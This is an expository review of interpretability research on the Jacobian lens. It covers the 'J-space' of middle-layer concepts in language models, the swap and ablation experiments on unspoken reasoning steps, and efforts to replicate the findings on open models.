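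Facts are also rarely stored in a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret how the model recalls it.

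## Measuring each layer's average effect on later words

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read neurons far from the output. The method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts, and uses that estimate to translate activations into words. Most of the paper's results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

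### From a small change to a list of words

Let h_l,t be the stream after layer l at position t. A slight change to one of its numbers alters the final layer's vector at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later number. It is exact only for very small changes. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

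J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The average covers every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the data used in pretraining. This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own final steps:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "tea" and the second as the score for "war". If the stream at a middle layer is (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "tea" first. But if later layers usually cancel the first number and add the same amount to the second, J_l turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "war" first.

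The method needs no training, only repeated backward passes through the model. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. A lens built from only ten texts did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding unstated intermediate steps.

### What the averaging keeps

A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general readiness to output a word with how it uses the concept in that text. Averaging over many texts separates the two. Suppose pushing the stream along a "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in each of 30 texts. In each text it also raises the score of one other word by 3, a different one each time, such as "Paris" in a text about capitals and "euro" in one about money. On average, "France" gains 0.5 and each of the other words gains 0.1.

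Including later positions has a similar effect, because the lens also picks up words the model might produce later. A 128-token text has 8,256 pairs in which the second position is the same as the first or later, and the two are the same in only 128 of them. Effects are probably larger in those 128, since a change can reach later positions only through attention. Gurnee and colleagues also tried counting only the current position or only later ones, and their main results changed little.

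An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found that in four open models it did not, and worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the averaged effect is

|J_l v| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of v's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ is the share that remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c is the share of that remainder left after averaging over texts. For example, if a direction's effect has an average size of 4, but half of it cancels out between positions and half of the rest cancels out between texts, the averaged effect has size 1. A direction whose effect has size 2 and doesn't cancel out would stand out more.

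The lens therefore favors directions whose effect is large, steady from one word to the next, and similar across texts. A document's topic fits this description, but a word's part of speech changes too quickly. Ostrow and colleagues analyzed the matrix's strongest directions, not the directions for individual tokens, and left out effects on the current position. In the open models, the lens's directions had more consistent effects than random directions did, as the theory predicts.

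It is less clear how far ahead the effects captured by the lens extend. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the lens finds patterns that make a word more likely at some point in the future. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues argue that it mainly reflects a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon. Ostrow and colleagues object that this analysis relies on a theorem for normally distributed data, and that activations are far from normal.

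### Comparison with the other lenses

The logit lens is the special case where J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The two lenses agree at the last layer, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, because no later layers remain to change the vector. Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens corrects for later layers, but it is trained to match the final prediction, so it tends to show the final answer rather than intermediate steps.

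One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts had the answer "red" and required the model to identify Mars first. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced only fragments such as "vah" before 58% depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth on.

They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known unstated steps. The Jacobian lens found these steps most often in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two of them. The tuned lens found them least often. On multi-step factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unstated step also changed the output about twice as much (in KL divergence) as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

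The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's output, and the tuned lens was the best. So how early a lens predicts the final answer is a poor measure of how well it shows the model's intermediate steps.

The comparison also helps interpret the common-word guesses that Gupta and colleagues read from early layers with the tuned lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b_l, which is the same for every text. At least in this model, early tuned-lens predictions give little information about what the model has computed from the text.

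Gurnee and colleagues still found the simpler logit lens useful, because it shows much of the same content in the later middle layers.

### What counts as J-space

Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector, which is the matching row of W_U J_l. Because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, combinations of these vectors can produce practically any activation, usually in many ways. The J-space contains only activations that are positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25.

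In the simplest example, three J-lens vectors lie in a plane and only one can be used at a time. The J-space is then three half-lines starting at the origin. A point between two of them is outside the J-space, even though a combination of both vectors could produce it. In a real model, the J-space consists of a huge number of pieces, each with up to 25 dimensions.

Real activations are almost never entirely in the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues look for the closest point in the J-space and call it the activation's J-space component. Swapping J-lens vectors changes the model's answers in predictable ways, so the model uses at least some of this component.

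The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "J-space" to mean the range of layers where the lens works best. In the original definition, every layer has a J-space, and researchers have to find out by experiment which layers' J-spaces contain anything meaningful.

### Three blocks of layers

Gurnee and colleagues measured how similar each token's J-lens vector was to every other token's within each layer. They then used centered kernel alignment to measure how closely these patterns of similarity matched between pairs of layers. Two layers match well if, for example, "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "tax" in both.

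The layers of Sonnet 4.5 formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short one at the end. The transitions between blocks were more gradual in some other models, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

Four other statistics put the middle block at about 38 to 92% depth.

- Next-token agreement is how often the lens's top tokens include the model's most likely next token.
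- Excess kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above the rest of the vocabulary, and zero when the scores follow a bell curve.
- Persistence measures whether the top token at one position also scores high at nearby positions, compared with randomly shuffled ones.
- Dimensionality is the share of the stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors.

| Statistic | First block | Middle block | Last block |
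|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
| Dimensionality | low | much higher | rises a little more |

In the middle block, a few words stand out. They tend to persist across several positions, and most of them are not the next word. Gurnee and colleagues call this block the workspace, after global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that people become aware of information when a small shared system makes it available to many parts of the brain. The researchers don't claim that the model has the same architecture, since the brain's version depends on signals that loop back, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass.

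All of these statistics come from the same lens, so they are not independent evidence. Some of the change at the end is guaranteed, because the lens becomes the logit lens there and the final layer has to produce the next token. The data also show that most of this change happens in the last few layers.

Kurtosis can be misleading on its own. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) warn that high values in early layers may come from the current input token or the geometry of the lens.

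The boundary at 92% is also later than those from studies of hidden-state geometry, which ranged from 63 to 85%. Both the models and the events being measured differ. Directions can start to change well before the next token dominates the lens's top ranks.

The model's weights give some support for the boundary near 38% depth. In the middle block, the next layer's MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but before that block it responded about equally to both. Part of this amplification may come from the method itself, since the lens favors directions with large effects. However, a measurement that didn't use the lens also changed near the boundary. Attention heads there differed more than usual in how strongly they picked up what MLP neurons write.

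Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1% of middle-block heads that best pass J-lens vectors from one position to another. When they removed these heads, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads. Yet the model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Much of what the lens reads in the middle layers therefore has little effect on the very next word.

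### Thinking of fruit while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", one of the tokens that make up "crookedly". In the middle layers, the top tokens included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", the next piece of the word. The model output only the copied sentence.

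When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers, it again switched to the next token.

These examples show that the middle layers can hold content unrelated to the current output, but they are weaker evidence that the model chose to think about that content. In follow-up tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it at the top of the readout in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. According to Ostrow and colleagues, the lens is also especially good at finding concepts that stay active over many positions, and an instruction to keep thinking about something would keep a concept active in this way.

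"Orange" could still be in the residual stream after the lens's output switches to "edly". Near the end, the lens mostly shows what affects the current prediction, because layers there can hardly influence later positions. It could miss information about the fruit that doesn't affect that prediction, like the abstract content that Cheng and colleagues' probes detected in the last layers of other models.

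### What happens to an ambiguous word

The apparent start of the middle block could be an artifact if the lens simply can't read earlier layers. To look for a change there without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs that were partly one word and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors of two countries, A and B:

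(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The experiment mixed two countries, A and B, in the input and varied A's share, α, from 0 to 1, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. It measured how far each layer's activation moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. In early layers, the activation roughly followed the mixture, so an input that was 30% A produced an activation about 30% of the way to A. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activation stayed close to its value for B until α reached a threshold, then switched sharply to near its value for A.

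The sharpness of the switch was measured by the range of α over which the activation moved from 10% to 90% of the way. This range is 0.8 for an activation that follows the mixture exactly. The measured range shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% depth. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors switched somewhat more sharply than the rest.

In the most ambiguous mixtures, the activations were about halfway between the two countries on average. In early layers, individual trials were near the halfway point too. By about 50% depth, the J-space component was close to one country or the other in most trials, while the rest of the activation was still near the halfway point in many of them. Later in the middle block, both parts had settled on one country.

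This is good evidence that something changes in the model over a range of layers around the start of the middle block. It shows when the model settles on one reading of a word, which may not be when the word's meaning first becomes available. With unmixed input, the country's name appeared in the lens after only a few layers, so the first block is not completely unreadable, although in this case the lens may just be picking up the input word.

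### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active J-lens vectors in each activation by reconstructing it from more and more of them, stopping when the next vector improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers and had a median of about 25 in the middle block. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions did.

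Directions that explain little of the variance in activations can still have a large effect on later layers. Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions selected by averaging Jacobians can explain almost any share of the variance, because variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, not how much the direction influences later layers.

Anthropic's summary says that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts, but the paper cautions that several J-lens vectors may represent the same concept. For instance, after the model read "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

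Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested capacity with lists of 80 words, counting a word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any point, based on each word's best rank across the middle layers, but only one or two were present at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model hadn't read yet, so the model was probably representing the category rather than remembering each item. When a list switched from animals to colors, the animals largely disappeared from the readout after a single color.

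Whether two pieces of content appear at the same token also depends on what the model does with them. When the model had to hold two concepts while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But a concept and the answer to a calculation rarely appeared together. At tokens where one was present, the other appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control.

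Most sparse autoencoder features also lie outside the J-space. At any layer, at most about 15% of the features pointed clearly to a few words and did not mainly predict the next token. One of these represented the idea of a limit and was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where "limit" was not about to follow. Features outside the J-space often tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

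### Where the method falls short

The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black", for example, and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Extensions can read whole phrases, but they take more preparation or computation. The readout is also an unordered list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the model connects them. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognize.

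They also acknowledge that they drew the boundary at 92% after looking at the data and have no principled way to tell a workspace representation from one that drives the output. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle block too.

One of their experiments shows that the boundary is blurred. They used 63 prompts that hinted at a concept, such as France, and asked the model to name either that concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's J-lens vector at 75 to 92% depth made the model less likely to say the concept's name in both cases, so these layers already help to produce the output. Removing it at 38 to 54% depth hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to say the name when asked for something else. The role of a J-lens vector can therefore change within the middle block.

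The biggest uncertainty is about the first third of the layers. They may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form the lens can't read. Averaging gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. The more layers between an activation and the output, the more its effect can depend on context, and context-dependent effects cancel out in the average. The low dimensionality of early J-lens vectors would fit either explanation.

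Other studies haven't settled the question. Gong and colleagues place the start of the middle block at only 12 to 15% depth in four of five open models, which suggests that an empty first third isn't a general feature of transformers. Another lens, the R-lens, calculates the Jacobian differently to limit the build-up of errors, and its developers report cleaner readings of early layers. However, *U-Space* (2026), which uses these lenses to study uncertainty in language models, found no improvement in the early layers on its task.

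## Editing unspoken steps of reasoning

A model might complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" by first identifying the animal as a spider, without writing the word. A lens can find "spider" in the middle layers, but it might be a by-product that the model didn't use to reach "8". Researchers can test this by replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" while the model runs. If the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the answer should change to "6".

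These edits build on two earlier lines of research, one on which language the middle layers use and one on questions that require two facts.

### English on the way to Chinese

About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens inside the model when neither the question nor the answer is in English. One task was to translate French words into Chinese. Given "fleur", the 7B model correctly output the Chinese character for "flower", but the logit lens showed the English word "flower" in intermediate layers. The researchers avoided the tuned lens, which tends to miss such intermediate steps.

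In the first half of the 70B model's layers, the lens spread its probability nearly evenly over the vocabulary. The English word then dominated until about 88% depth, where the Chinese word took over. The same order appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word. The English stage was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word.

Wendler and colleagues doubt that the model literally translates into English first. While the English word dominated, only a small part of the residual stream lay along directions that matter for the unembedding, and this part grew just as the Chinese word replaced it. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words, because so much of the model's training data was English. The logit lens would then display the closest word. They read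 the layers without editing them, so their experiments can't show whether the model needs this English-like stage to produce the Chinese answer.

### Two-step questions that resolve too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to work out that John Lennon performed the song, and then that Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built about 82,000 such questions. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of the performer is", because it might answer those without taking both steps.

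Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to locate the steps. This method pastes an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, which the activation replaces. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the activation contained information about him. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the question. The table shows the average depth at which each first became readable.

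| Model | Bridge entity, correct answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, correct answers | Wrong answers repaired (editing "Imagine" / last token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 28% | 51% | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19% | 19% | 42% | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 37% | 38% | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 17% | 15% | 44% | 66% / 56% |
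| Pythia 12B | 14% | 18% | 38% | 63% / 62% |

When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity came first, as expected if they take the steps in order. The wrong answers in the table are cases where the model could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. Biran and colleagues think the first step often finishes too late in these cases, leaving the second step to layers that don't contain the necessary fact. The depths support this only modestly, since the delay is clear in Llama 3 8B, small or absent in most of the other models, and slightly reversed in Pythia 6.9B.

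Their better evidence comes from an edit called back-patching, which produced the last column of the table. They took an activation from a later layer, pasted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This effectively gives the model more layers to finish the computation. It repaired 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. But they counted an answer as repaired if any combination of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, so some repairs may be due to chance.

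In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on invented facts. They divided the facts into two groups, A and B. The model learned every fact individually, but the two-step questions in its training used only facts from group A. It learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact came from group A, even if the first came from group B. When the second fact came from group B, it did no better than chance, however long they trained it.

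The researchers argue that learning a single fact doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up. In a one-step question, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5 of 8, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers need to look up a fact about it. Consistent with this, a linear map could predict the last layer's activation from layer 5's almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions. When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the same lookup could run twice, the model succeeded on all the question types. Full-size models see many facts in many combinations, which may be why they fail on only some two-step questions.

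### From spider to ant

Back-patching shows that some failures can be repaired, but it moves a whole activation, which contains much more than the bridge entity. The swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* changes only the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for "spider", v_t the vector for "ant", and V the matrix whose columns are v_s and v_t. The edit has three steps.

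1. Measure how much of each vector the activation h contains: c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
2. Exchange the two amounts in c, which gives c′.
3. Replace the activation with h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors of related concepts overlap. Suppose v_s and v_t each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5. An activation equal to 3v_s then has a dot product of 1.5 with v_t, although it contains no "ant". The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 3 of "spider" and 0 of "ant". If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit subtracts 2.5v_s and adds 2.5v_t.

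In the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues made this change at every token position in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. The edit contained neither number, so later layers must have retrieved the leg count for the new animal.

The same procedure addresses a question Wendler and colleagues left open, whether a model uses its English-aligned representation to produce output in another language. When Sonnet 4.5 read a question in Chinese asking for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long". So the model does use the English-aligned representation, at least in this example. The edit doesn't show whether that representation is an English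 word or a concept that lies close to one.

The unspoken step can also be a decision. In another prompt, the model read a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to answer with a single letter, either repeating its choice or switching. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one, even though the prompt mentioned both strategies. Exchanging these representations between the two versions of the prompt reversed the choice in both. A similar edit to the planned rhyme of a couplet changed the words leading up to it.

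The swap made the expected new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These tests used 50 two-step factual questions, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. Vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked less often in all three models. In the earlier Minerva-7B result, however, directions from the logit lens worked about as well, so the advantage may depend on the model or the task.

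### Does the step come before the answer?

The "spider" vector might already partly encode "8", and the "ant" vector "6", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, over different ranges of layers. If the first swap worked only because the vectors partly encoded the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

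A calculation with two unspoken results shows the order more directly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it correctly answered with 49. The lens showed none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 in the first third of the layers. All three then rose in the ranking together, but 21 reached first place at around 71% depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Transplanting activations confirmed that each number affected the calculation at about the depth where the lens showed it.

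Csordás and colleagues found no such step-by-step computation in Llama 3.1 70B. Their depth score, based on effects at later positions, would miss steps that follow one another at a single position. But the independence they saw among second-half layers is hard to reconcile with a result at 79% depth that builds on one at 71%. The models may differ, or second-half layers may build on one another only for problems that require it.

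Not every model that could compute in this order seems to do so. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same four layers repeatedly and so seems well suited to working in steps. They analyzed 67 problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 that the model had solved without written reasoning. The intermediate result did not become readable before the final one. Both rose quickly in rank over the first few repetitions, and the final result generally ranked higher. However, Huginn solved only 19% of such problems, and what the researchers could read depended heavily on the layer and the lens. The order in Opus 4.5 may reflect a skill that Huginn, a much weaker model, lacks.

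### A small part with most of the effect

A direction found by another method might represent a concept just as well as a J-lens vector does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at the country in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component and a remainder.

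The J-space component typically explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but it accounted for most of the effect of swaps on 90 two-step questions.

| What the swap exchanged | Expected new answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test of why changing the remainder succeeded 28% of the time. Changing it in one layer might lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which would then change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues prevented this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, and the success rate fell to 6%. They conclude that even the remainder works mostly through the J-space.

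That conclusion is probably right, but the control is a stricter test than it appears, because holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept there at full strength. One part of the activation then represents "China" and the other "France". The 6% shows that the J-space component usually determines the output when the two conflict, which is slightly different from showing that the remainder has no effect of its own. The lens also tends to pick out directions with large effects, which gives the J-space some advantage. Even so, a component with a small share of the variance redirected a chain of reasoning as often as the J-lens vectors themselves, which the lens's construction doesn't guarantee.

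### Tasks that ignore the swap

A model can use a fact through the J-space in one task and use the same fact without the J-space in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
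| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four tasks changed to match the swap almost every time, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" was about equally readable with the lens in all the tasks, so a concept can be readable whether or not the task depends on it. To continue the text, the model could presumably take the language from the passage's tokens, which the edit didn't change.

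In a second experiment, the researchers edited every token. The model read text broken into lines of similar width, and the researchers varied its next task. When it continued the text, it broke the line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers at any position. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, it answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. Numbers appeared at even more positions when the model had to give only the first letter of the count, "F" for "forty-six".

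The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The count changed to "65" and the letter to "S", but the line break stayed where it was. The model needs some measure of line width to place the break, so it must have one outside the J-space. It seems to put the width into words only when the task requires a number.

Grammar and style follow the same pattern. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a passage in British spelling, it chose "colour", but the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the dialect, the name appeared at several positions. In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space component from a probe for past tense. A sentence in the past tense raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine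 that a sentence was in the past tense put "past" in the lens but hardly changed the probe's reading.

Gurnee and colleagues call a task "flexible" if it needs the J-space and "automatic" if it doesn't. They have no rule that predicts which kind a new task will be, so for now the terms mostly describe the experimental results.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test more generally what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a range of middle layers. They kept any vector for one of the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those would have deleted the output itself. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

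Under heavy ablation, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed far less at most positions. Where they did change, they were still fluent but more generic, and they no longer reflected something the model had inferred, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

In tests on fourteen tasks, even heavy ablation hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's MMLU scores or its ability to classify sentiment, judge grammar, pick the odd one out, or find an answer in a given passage. But the ablated model fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, translating, answering trivia questions, and writing sonnets.

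The division doesn't closely follow the amount of reasoning a task requires. MMLU and the trivia test, TriviaQA, both mainly test factual knowledge, but scores fell only on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Most of the tasks where performance held up involve choosing from a few options or copying from the text. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much damage it takes to change a task's score, since a slightly damaged representation can still favor the right option out of four. That can't explain the swap experiments, though, where single edits reversed some answers and left others intact.

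On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, ablation did much less harm when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing replaces storage in the J-space. If a model solving (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 writes down "21", later positions can read the number from the text, starting at the first layer, so the model no longer has to hold it internally while it works on the next step.

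Writing a step down also returns a late result to the early layers, much as back-patching does, so the model can use its full depth on it again. That would explain why writing steps down helps so much even in a model that can repeat its layers, such as Huginn. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved at most 5% of GSM8K problems, and running its layers more than 32 times didn't help further. With written steps, it solved 25% under strict scoring.

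The protection has limits, since pruning experiments by Gromov and colleagues suggest that arithmetic worked out in writing still depends on deep layers, even if it needs less of what the J-space holds.

### Failed swaps

If many computations share the J-space, they should all be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the France vector for the China vector in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to match. They then ran 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The expected answer ranked first in only 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

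At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, compared with 34 of 96 for months and animals together and none of 48 for number words. The best predictor of success was how strongly the original concept's vector was present before the edit. If the activation contains little of the "seven" vector, exchanging it for "nine" barely changes anything. In most failures, the model still gave its original answer and ranked the expected new one lower.

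Swaps between number words could fail because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in the J-space along directions that don't match the vectors for the words. Swaps don't fail for all numbers, since those from the forties to the sixties worked when the model had to report a line's width.

Swaps can also fail when a name spans several tokens, because the lens covers only single tokens. Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first pieces of two composers' names, did not change which composer the model reasoned about. Gurnee and colleagues then built vectors for whole words from the model's average activation just before each word was due. Swapping the whole-word vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. These vectors worked about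 equally well for short and long names, so at least some failures come from the lens's vocabulary and not from the model's reasoning.

Even successful swaps are imperfect evidence, because they create activations that the model would probably never produce. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", most of the activation still comes from a sentence about an animal that spins webs. The edit also makes the same change at every position and in many layers, which stops later layers from restoring the original. Doubling the edit's strength moves the activation even further from normal. When the answer changes to exactly the expected word, general damage is an unlikely cause, but the edit may make the model rely on the J-space more than it normally would.

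### More than one route to an answer

A successful swap proves that later layers can compute an answer from the bridge entity, but not that they always do. The collapse under ablation suggests that Sonnet 4.5 depended on the J-space to answer the two-step questions in the test, but the ablation removed ten vectors at every token, so it may also have removed vectors that the model needed to understand the question.

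Longer questions provide some evidence for other routes. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that required up to four facts. With two facts, it found the same order as Biran and colleagues. With four, in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the question's last token at about 13% depth on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at its own position at 18%. A strict chain, in which each step depends on the result of the one before it, can't produce that order.

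Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many facts loosely associated with the question, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant one. Because readouts from early layers are noisy, they repeated the analysis with two filters and still found the inversion. They also disrupted early activations at the last few tokens, which clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in the older GPT-J but had much less effect in Llama 3 8B. Early answers therefore seem to matter more in weaker models, while the better model depended more on information from the subject of the question.

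Training can also create a direct link that skips the bridge entity. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that when fine-tuned language models answered two-step questions correctly, they had consistently formed an association between the subject and the final answer. In their theoretical analysis, even a one-layer model, which can't do a sequence of lookups across layers, can answer unseen two-step questions this way if training also teaches it to map each bridge entity to itself. For "Imagine", a model might reach Yoko Ono through John Lennon or through a direct association with the song, and swapping Lennon for another musician tests only the route through Lennon.

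## Repeating the middle-layer findings on other models

Almost all the swap and ablation results for the J-space come from Claude models. Anthropic doesn't release their weights, so outside researchers have to test the findings on open models. Before publication, the company asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), Nanda separates four claims:

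- Models store some intermediate results of a computation in a shared internal space, a kind of working memory.
- Both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can read this space, and the Jacobian lens reads it better.
- The Jacobian lens is useful in practice, for example in safety audits.
- The space is analogous to the global workspace of neuroscience.

Nanda accepts the first two claims, finds the third somewhat persuasive and takes no strong position on the fourth. Nanda's doubts mostly concern details. Finer properties of the space, such as its capacity, may not carry over to other models. The English words in the readouts of foreign-language prompts could partly be an artifact, because English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors and so get more extreme scores. Nanda also regards the J-space as only an approximation of the working memory. For example, a model that splits numbers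 into digits probably still has a direction for "twenty-two", but a lens limited to single tokens can't show it.

### What the logit lens already finds

Nanda explains why both lenses work with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before the later words determine which one is needed. Many later computations might use "basketball", so sharing one direction for the concept is efficient. One of those computations is outputting the word, which would explain why the direction is fairly close to the word's unembedding vector and why the logit lens works.

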